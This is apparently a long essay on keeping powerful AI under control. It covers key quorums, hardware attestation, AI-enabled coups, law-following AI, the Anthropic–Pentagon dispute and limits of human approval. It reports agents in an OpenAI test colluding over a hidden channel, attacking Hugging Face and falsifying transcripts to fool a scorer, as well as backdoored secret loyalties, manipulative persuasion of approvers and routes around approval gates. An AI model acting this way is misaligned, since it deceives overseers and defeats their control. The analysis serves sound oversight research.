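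Requiring several signatures makes a stolen key less useful but lets more people block a renewal. If five governments all have to sign, an attacker can stop the chips by disrupting one of them, whereas if any one government can sign, stealing a single key is enough to keep the chips running. Requiring three of the five would force an attacker to disrupt three governments or steal three keys, so the protection would depend heavily on who holds the keys.

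### Harmful and harmless computations

Even perfect hardware could not show how people used the results of a computation. A security company and a criminal gang looking for the same software flaw would produce equivalent receipts. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining the receipts with information from inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

They also propose using the hardware to keep other safeguards in place. A developer could encrypt a model so that it ran only on approved devices, and only together with a classifier that blocked dangerous requests. The customer could use the model privately in their own data centre but couldn't copy it, retrain it or switch off the classifier. This would give developers an option between keeping a model on their own machines and publishing it for anyone to alter.

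The classifier would try to recognise harmful requests, so the chip would not need to. But the hardware could only guarantee that the classifier was running, and a sealed enclosure would not help the classifier catch attacks it otherwise misses.

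## Who holds the keys and what limits them

If a lock makes an AI obey only authorised people, those people gain whatever power the AI has. In the building firm that power is modest. The finance director could steal from the company's account, and the police could then arrest her. It would be much harder to arrest a head of government who held the only keys to thousands of AI agents that could plan operations, break into networks and fly armed drones. A more secure lock would make this worse, because nobody else could take control of the agents.

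### Coups that need very few people

In *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a tiny group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. They consider systems that surpass top human experts in skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They expect the most likely plotters to be heads of state, military officials and leaders of top AI projects, and think a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

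A coup currently takes many willing people. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government if they are to stay in power. Any of those people can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out badly on purpose.

A leader who replaced the people whose cooperation they need with AI systems loyal only to the leader would no longer depend on those people. The leader would be the authorised operator and the systems would be working as designed, so nobody would have to steal a key or bypass a gate.

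Secret loyalties are a separate danger, because the head of an AI project could train a system to serve their own interests while it appears to serve its buyer. Researchers give the example of a military robot that passes its security tests and later takes part in a coup. Even if a government held all the keys to such robots and approved every deployment properly, the robots could still serve the person who trained them.

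A small group could also gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities and use them to build power until it could stage a coup. The access tiers for models that can hack already create a mild version of this problem, because a company's staff can use models that the company withholds from almost everyone else.

A human coup could also help a misaligned AI. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* commented on the forum LessWrong that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and couldn't easily use people to control it. An AI with aims of its own could then take the power for itself.

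No one has staged such a coup, so the argument relies on reasoning about future systems. Replacing an army would also take a great many armed machines. Exclusive access is the more immediate risk because it requires only a sufficiently capable model and a few people willing to misuse it.

### Howard's case against restricted access

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had raised a similar objection two years earlier. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and considered licensing their developers.

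Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can make a computer that is impossible to misuse. A regulator who insisted on safety would therefore have to limit the public to a restricted service, such as ChatGPT, while people inside the company still had the full model. If AI became powerful enough, outsiders would try to obtain the full model through bribery or theft, or by getting jobs at the company or its regulator. Howard thought a board that licensed developers might become "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

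He would regulate what people do with AI instead. Those who caused harm would be liable for it, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose the connection. He favoured open models because he expected the well-meaning majority, with good tools, to protect society better than a few companies could.

Howard wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful because models cannot cause harm until someone uses them. That premise has become harder to defend, since AI agents have now attacked outsiders during their developers' own safety tests. Howard could reply that a test is a kind of use, but regulators who waited until a product was on sale would have missed those attacks.

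Davidson and colleagues worry about exclusive access and want AI projects to share their best systems with several parties. Howard has the same worry but leans towards sharing them with everyone. Publishing a model would end one group's monopoly on it, but nobody could then withhold it from a plotter. Publication also wouldn't make people equally powerful, because a government with 100,000 chips could run far more copies than a citizen with one.

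### What a quorum adds

A quorum keeps the lock but divides the authority to open it. Suppose three people hold keys to a powerful model, and any two must sign before it takes on a new kind of task. If each holder has a 1% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are corrupt is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. If each holder is unavailable 5% of the time, the chance that at least two are missing is

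3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007,

so the rule blocks legitimate use about 0.7% of the time. Other rules give different trade-offs:

| Signatures required | Chance that corrupt holders can act alone | Share of legitimate uses blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 1 of 3 | 3% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 14% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of three keyholders to agree protects against both corruption and absence better than relying on a single holder. Requiring all three gives the most protection against corruption, but at least one of them will be absent about one time in seven.

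All of these figures assume that the holders go wrong independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of something that sways all three at once. The chance of failure is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.0103,

or about 1%, roughly the same as with one holder. Requiring three signatures out of five barely helps, because the shared 1% remains.

All three key holders could be compromised together. A chief executive might be able to dismiss them all, or a government might threaten their families. If they all use the same model of signing device, one flaw could expose every key. If the agent prepares the briefing they all read before signing, a false statement in it could mislead even honest holders, and each would be reassured by the others' agreement.

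Quorum designers should therefore choose holders with different employers, sources of information and equipment, and preferably in different countries. Three vice-presidents who report to the same person offer much less protection than three independent holders.

In Chandra and colleagues' scheme, people vote on whether an AI agent may keep running. To guard against capture, the scheme requires a minimum level of support even if nobody objects, so a handful of people can't authorise the agent while everyone else is inattentive. Under their formula, ten people could reach a minimum of 100 by contributing 1 each, but one person alone would have to contribute 100. The agent cannot contribute, though it could try to persuade people who can.

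### An AI that refuses its own operator

When every key holder wants the same abuse, a quorum will approve it. The AI itself might still refuse.

In *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter proposed that developers design AI agents to reject illegal actions. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that these agents would do so even when the actions served the people they worked for.

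The proposal draws on the law that governs people who act on someone else's behalf. An employee who commits a crime on the boss's orders is still accountable for it, so a dishonest boss has to find someone willing to take that risk. An AI agent cannot go to prison, so unless its developers train it to refuse, it gives the boss a capable helper without an employee's usual reason to say no.

With training of this kind, a constraint on the AI would also act as a check on its operators. If a president with valid keys ordered AI soldiers to arrest the legislature, the hardware would verify the order, but the soldiers would still refuse it. Their refusal would restore part of the protection that human soldiers provide.

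This protection would be more fragile, though, because copies of one model share the same training, while soldiers make up their own minds, at least to some extent. A false story that got one copy to obey would probably work on many of the others.

The law is also an incomplete guide. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when people take them but could do great damage at an AI system's speed or scale. For example, large numbers of agents might learn to get around rules written to stop people from manipulating financial markets. Many laws depend on intent, which courts cannot easily apply to a machine. A leader who has taken over the legislature can also make their own abuses of power legal.

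Critics fear the opposite failure, in which a model overrules people who are in the right. It might misread the law or the facts when there is no time to appeal, and a misaligned model could present its disobedience as a moral objection. Voters also cannot remove the company that decided what the model would refuse, as they can a president.

People remain in charge if a model openly declines a task and lets them do it another way, but not if it sabotages the work, deceives them or resists replacement. But a model that accepts replacement can only delay a determined operator, who can switch to another model or have this one retrained. OpenAI, for example, had legitimate reasons for training a version of its model to complete hacking requests that the ordinary version refused.

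### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A dispute in 2026 tested how far an AI company can restrict its most powerful customer, the U.S. Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. This account relies mainly on the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

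American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

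Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also wrote that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, but accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

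On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced that no military contractor could do business with it. He made the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. The next day his under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here".

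#### What Anthropic could control

Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found no support for this in the government's records. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that once it had delivered a model, it could not alter it, shut it down or see what the department typed into it. The two prohibitions existed only in a contract, and Anthropic might never have found out if the department had broken them.

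Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. People at Anthropic would then have had to approve a few unusual operations, and an unanswered call could have delayed one. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operational decisions.

Trained refusals had caused a smaller problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this. Unlike a contract term, a trained refusal takes effect even if the company can't see what the customer is doing.

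#### Two courts, two laws

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

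On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that the person needs no bad motive, saying the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The judges accepted that Anthropic might have no remote off-switch, but pointed out that it shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version.

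The majority also took seriously the danger of a model refusing at the wrong moment. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. At the May hearing, he worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

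Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deceptive, subversive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority's ruling could make ordinary licence terms a reason to exclude a company. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, criticised Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

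The majority is right that a developer can influence a model without a remote switch, but this is true of every developer, including those that accept the department's terms. The risk is a good reason to test each new version before using it, as the department and its cloud providers already do, but a weaker reason to single out the supplier that stated its limits in advance.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C.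 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The second designation stands until a court decides otherwise.

A law-following model would not have resolved this dispute. The department asked for all lawful uses, and such a model would allow them by design, except where its interpretation of the law differed from the department's. Anthropic wanted two limits that were stricter than the law.

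### The Pentagon's own rule on autonomous weapons

The department already had a policy on one of those two subjects in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it revised in 2023. The directive calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but senior officials must review many such weapons before the military develops or fields them.

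A commander can exercise human judgment in this sense by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon that then picks its own targets, without a human in the loop for each strike. In the building firm, this would be closer to authorising the agent for an afternoon than to approving the $48,000 payment.

The directive and Anthropic's contract both limited autonomous weapons. The department's leaders can revise the directive because it is the department's own policy, but they could not remove the limit from the contract without Anthropic's agreement, which is why Hegseth saw it as a veto. The contract was therefore the more independent check on the department, although Anthropic is an unelected company.

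### Combining quorum, refusal and audit

Quorums, refusals and outside audits protect against different malicious operators, and none of them protects against all.

| Malicious operator | Quorum | Refusal by the model | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corrupt key holder | Stops most abuse, if the others are independent | Stops orders that are plainly abusive | Can find abuse afterwards |
| All the key holders together | None | Can stop the order, until they retrain or replace the model | Can alert courts or the public |
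| A developer who trains in a secret loyalty | Little, since honest holders would approve the system | None, since the model serves the developer | The main defence, if auditors can detect the loyalty |
| A government that can change the rules | Only if some holders are beyond its control | Lasts until it finds another supplier | Depends on whether courts or legislators will act |

A quorum and regular audits are usually enough to guard against a single corrupt operator, such as an embezzling finance director. The second approver stops most thefts, and auditors can check whether the two approvers are colluding.

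If all the key holders are corrupt, only the model can refuse at the moment they give an order, and its refusal offers little protection if they can retrain it. A quorum of different people should therefore have to approve any change to the model. Outside auditors should test each version, and hardware attestation could show them that the operator is running the version they tested. The auditors also need the right to publish without the operator's permission, which METR did not have when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

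Secret loyalties are the hardest case because auditors would have to find a behaviour that the developer had deliberately hidden. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect even an increase in the risk from ordinary misalignment. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one disloyal AI would not control all of them.

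Having several suppliers makes refusals less effective, because an operator needs only one model that will comply. Suppose each of four suppliers' models would refuse a particular abusive order 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all four refuse is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the operator would find a model that complies about one time in three. A law requiring every supplier to train its models to refuse the same orders would reduce that chance, but a government planning the abuse could try to repeal the law first.

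## Whether human approval can keep up with more capable AI

Quorums and approval gates depend on people who have time to decide and understand what they are deciding. More capable AI could leave those people with too little time or understanding. It could also find ways to bypass the gate, or break the cryptography that makes approvals hard to forge.

### Speed

In a 2023 talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed keeping people in charge by requiring AI to get a person's approval before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or firing someone. He expected AI to outperform people at basically all jobs if it kept improving, which would give companies, and perhaps armies and governments, strong reasons to let it make their decisions.

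The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, not just press "OK", so the AI might have to teach her the background and even quiz her. Schulman thought developers could start at once, since an assistant should already ask before it spends money or gives a password to another site.

He also called the idea "deeply flawed". He expected a lot of pressure to drop the requirement because it would slow everything down. He worried even more that regulators would face pressure to extend it to protect jobs, until it stopped AI from doing useful work.

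Schulman's version is an AI-side constraint because the model itself would enforce it. He assumed that developers had kept alignment under control. A bank's approval gate does not depend on that assumption, but it causes the same delay.

Suppose an agent does a job in 20 minutes and then waits four hours for approval, about as long as the code reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study took at first, so the job takes 260 minutes in total. If a better model does the work in two minutes, the job still takes 242 minutes, only 7% less. A competitor that skips the approval finishes in two minutes. Companies therefore gain more from dropping the approval as agents get faster.

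Agents already do a good deal of work without help. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

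The number of agents matters as much as their skill. By September, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*). That figure measures running time rather than useful results, but agents can generate approval requests even when their work is poor.

Suppose each agent takes one action a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour day. If 1% of actions need approval and a careful decision takes five minutes, the load on each person grows like this:

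| Agent workdays per person | Actions a day | Approvals a day | Time spent approving | Share of actions a person could approve in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1,488 | 15 | 1.2 hours | 0.8% |
| 10 | 4,800 | 48 | 4 hours | 0.25% |
| 30 | 14,400 | 144 | 12 hours | 0.08% |
| 100 | 48,000 | 480 | 40 hours | 0.025% |

Random spot checks would take less time but give much less protection. If people check one action in 100 and an agent needs three actions to do serious harm, the chance that they check none of the three is 0.99³, or about 97%.

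However, the number of approvals doesn't have to grow with the number of actions. The building firm takes on the same number of new suppliers each month whether one agent or 50 handle its bills, so the finance director could keep approving the first payment to each new account. She would fall behind only if the agents also let the firm do far more business. The agents' speed is a good argument against requiring approval for every step, but a weaker one against requiring it for a short list of rare, serious decisions, which is closer to what Schulman had in mind.

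### Judgment

A person with plenty of time can still approve something she doesn't understand. Suppose the agent proposes an update to the building firm's payment software and accurately lists every change. One change lets the program reuse an earlier approval if the bank's server is slow to respond. The director reads that line and sees nothing wrong with it, because she is not a programmer. Her approval would satisfy Breckenridge and colleagues' definition.

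Human approval can keep up more easily when checking a piece of work is easier than doing it. The cryptographer Matthew Green gives an easy case and a hard one in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). When an AI finds a complete attack on a signature scheme, anyone can run the code against a weakened version and see whether it recovers the key. Checking a subtler way to speed up an attack on a cipher is much harder and may need experts.

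Better agents also make the approver's job harder by making failures rarer. Someone reviewing inference code that fails three times out of four has good reason to read it closely. If agents improve to one failure in 100 attempts, the reviewer will see bad work about as rarely as Anthropic's testers saw dangerous commands, most of which the testers missed.

The agent might also persuade the approver to allow an action they would otherwise reject. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while chatting with either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who had a cash incentive to persuade them. They chose a wrong answer about 46% of the time when the model argued for it and 35% of the time when a person did.

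That model is now old, and developers can make models more persuasive on purpose. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Additional training raised the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

These experiments probably overstate the danger to a careful approver. Participants had little to lose from a wrong quiz answer and few ways to check what they were told, whereas the finance director can phone the supplier. When Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, the maintainer still refused to accept its code. But an agent that makes thousands of requests only needs to persuade someone occasionally.

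If only the bank supplies the facts on the approval screen, the agent can't use the screen to persuade the approver. This works for an invoice, but it conflicts with Schulman's proposal, because an AI that has to teach a person the background to a complicated decision also chooses what she learns. She could pass the AI's quiz and still have a biased understanding of the decision.

She could get help from a second AI instead. It might tell her that the new software reuses approvals, which would let one signature release several payments. She could recognise this danger once it was pointed out, and she could ask a programmer to confirm it. This help is useful even if she does not fully trust the second AI, because she can check what it tells her.

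Other dangers may be too complicated for her to confirm in time, even with an explanation. She then has to trust the assistant, so her approval is only as reliable as the assistant's alignment. Having an older, weaker model that developers understand better check the assistant would reduce the risk of deception, but that model might miss what a more capable assistant was doing. A second copy of the assistant's model would be capable enough, but could share its blind spots or aims.

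### Coverage

The computer security principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They added that the system needs a reliable way to identify who made each request, and that designers should be suspicious of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check. An "always allow" button on an approval prompt is such a shortcut.

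A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed how an isolation measure can leave a route open. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated anyway through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR and Redwood Research staff wrote after six days at OpenAI. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer graded them, not to steal the answers.

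The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A rule requiring a person to approve messages between agents would probably have caught none of these, because they travelled by a route that was not supposed to exist and so would have had no approval step. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said in its own report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack.

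Reading the logs afterwards would not have been a complete substitute. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, and they believe the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. But a person relying on those transcripts would also have been misled, so an approver needs a record that the agent cannot write to.

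Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. This is a concern for plans to have one AI check another's requests, because the checker might help the agent it is supposed to restrain. The investigators did not test this, and the agents had similar tasks and a shared interest in fooling the scorer. An assistant to the finance director would be in a different position, but its developers should test whether it would side with the agent.

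Closing every route around human approval becomes harder as systems grow. If a company has 100 routes to an action and each independently has a 99% chance of being properly closed, the chance that all of them are closed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An agent that is good at finding software flaws will look for the open ones. A flaw in the bank's own server could also let it send a payment without triggering the approval check. The check therefore depends on the security of all the software around it, which AI is getting better at attacking.

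This is a reason to put gates where there are only a few routes to an action, as with payments. A bank can concentrate its effort on the small program that releases money. Requiring approval for "any action that might harm an outsider" would mean putting a gate on almost everything an agent connected to the internet can do.

### Cryptography

A bank can rely on approval signatures only because nobody can work out a device's private key from its public key in a reasonable time. An agent with a method for doing so could sign payments without touching the director's device.

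In 2026, AI systems began to find weaknesses in this kind of mathematics. HAWK, a candidate in NIST's search for quantum-resistant signature schemes, had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the work took about 60 hours. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack affected no approval devices.

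AI also helped people factor larger numbers. RSA, a widely used signature and encryption system, is secure only while it is hard to split a large number into its two prime factors. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports that the public record for numbers from the RSA challenge had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September, Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's Devin agent, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 with Claude. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips. Weis said many organisations with large numbers of these chips could now break 1,024-bit keys.

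Modern attestation uses longer keys. Garrett (2026) explains in *What do we do with keys?* that most computer security chips (trusted platform modules, or TPMs) more than a couple of years old support only RSA with 2,048-bit keys and an elliptic-curve system called P-256. By the usual formula for the best published method, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, so the September records do not threaten 2,048-bit keys.

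#### The December warnings

P-256 may be at greater risk. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

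The statement gives few details. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies say they "aren’t an immediate threat to the public". Both companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

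Neither the companies nor the government named the affected algorithms, so outsiders have had to infer them. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptographic libraries of the Go programming language, concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA's list of algorithms to look for covers these curves but does not mention RSA.

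Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves and longer RSA keys. The advisory might therefore have used the same wording without any new attack. Google's response is harder to explain without one. In March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites, but Garrett points out that it will still trust their RSA-2048 keys. Until now, experts had rated P-256 as the stronger of the two. Valsorda is probably right, though nobody outside a small group knows how expensive an attack would be.

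If he is right, the problem affects many of the devices that could prove a person's approval. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) reports that every YubiKey 5 supports P-256 and that the curve is also common in TPMs and in phones' secure chips. Bitcoin uses a different 256-bit curve, but Garrett suspects it would be weak too, so a hardware wallet may not be a safer alternative. *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* (Chong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's cyber programme relies on such passkeys, so access to models that are good at hacking may also depend partly on P-256.

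Garrett estimates that physically extracting a key from a TPM costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more, a weak key in hardware is still safer than a strong key on a disk. This is less reassuring when the attacker is an AI agent, because it cannot open up a chip but could run the calculation needed to break the key.

Suppose breaking one key cost $10 million. No thief would spend that to redirect a single $48,000 invoice. But a thief who broke a manufacturer's root key could attest to devices that do not exist and, if the bank enrolled them, forge approvals for 1,000 such payments, worth $48 million. The most valuable targets are therefore the roots of trust and the keys that sign compute licences.

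Replacing these keys will take time. Hurst explains that adding a new root does not protect a system that still accepts the old one. A YubiKey's firmware can't be updated after manufacture, so Petersson expects its owner to need a new device for native post-quantum signatures. Thiers (2026) adds in *Passkeys in the post-quantum era* that passkeys need changes to attestation and secure channels as well as new algorithms. A bank would have to enrol every approver again, and an agent might try to interfere with enrolment.

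The new algorithms could have weaknesses too. In the same week as the NSA's advisory, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run, though the company said the method does not break the standards in practice. According to the joint statement, the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to this work.

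Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI could not have become good at breaking cryptography at a better time, because the world is already replacing its algorithms and can test the new ones first. He makes an exception if AI undermines all the hard problems that public-key cryptography depends on. Approval signatures would then need a different basis, and banks might have to go back to in-person visits.

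### Hardware with machine-checked proofs

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a formal proof that it obeys stated rules. They also want proofs about the hardware itself. A formal proof gives much stronger assurance than ordinary testing because it covers every possible input instead of a sample, and a small program called a proof checker can verify each step.

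For the finance director's device, the rule might be that it never signs a payment unless she pressed the button while that payment was on the screen. Engineers would write the rule in a formal language, and an AI would look for a proof that the device's code always obeys it. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because the proof checker would reject a false proof. The same method could show that a bank's server has no flaw that would let a payment bypass the gate.

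This would help with judgment as well as coverage. Suppose only a quarter of an agent's attempts to write such a program come with a valid proof. A human reviewer would have to work out which ones to accept, but a checker automatically rejects those without a valid proof, so the agent needs about four attempts on average to produce an acceptable program. The failed attempts use computing time but do not get into the device.

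The traditional objection to proving software correct was cost. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, after roughly 20 person-years of work. Few companies would fund that much work for a payment device, let alone repeat it after every update.

AI has made this objection much weaker, since models now write machine-checkable proofs of new mathematical results. If writing the proof accounted for 80% of the cost of a verified device and AI made that work 100 times cheaper, the total would fall by about 79%. But people would still have to decide what to prove and check that the physical device matched the design.

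Deciding what to prove may be the hardest part. Green warns that machine-checked proofs are very sensitive to how the theorem is stated, and that checking the statement often requires human experts. If the rule for the director's device covered the amount and the payee's name but not the account number, an AI could prove that the device obeyed the rule, and the fraudster would still get the $48,000. An untrustworthy AI that helped write the rule might leave such a gap on purpose.

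A narrow rule about a button and a signature can be stated precisely, unlike "this agent will not harm anyone". Even with a precise rule, nobody can predict everything a large neural network will do. Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI with general human-level abilities) in their paper's subtitle. But provable safety looks far more promising for gates than for the agents behind them, and an agent could still act through equipment that nobody had verified.

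A proof also describes a model of the device, and the model can be wrong. Someone might alter the chip at the factory, or heat it until it makes errors that the model leaves out. The proof checker could contain a bug that a capable AI would find and exploit. If P-256 were broken, the bank would accept forged approvals even if every proof about its software were correct.

Designers could prepare for this by letting updates change the device's signature algorithm. But whoever controls the updates could also change what the device signs, so the updates would need their own gate. Fixed firmware avoids that risk, but when its algorithm fails, the owner has to throw the device away.
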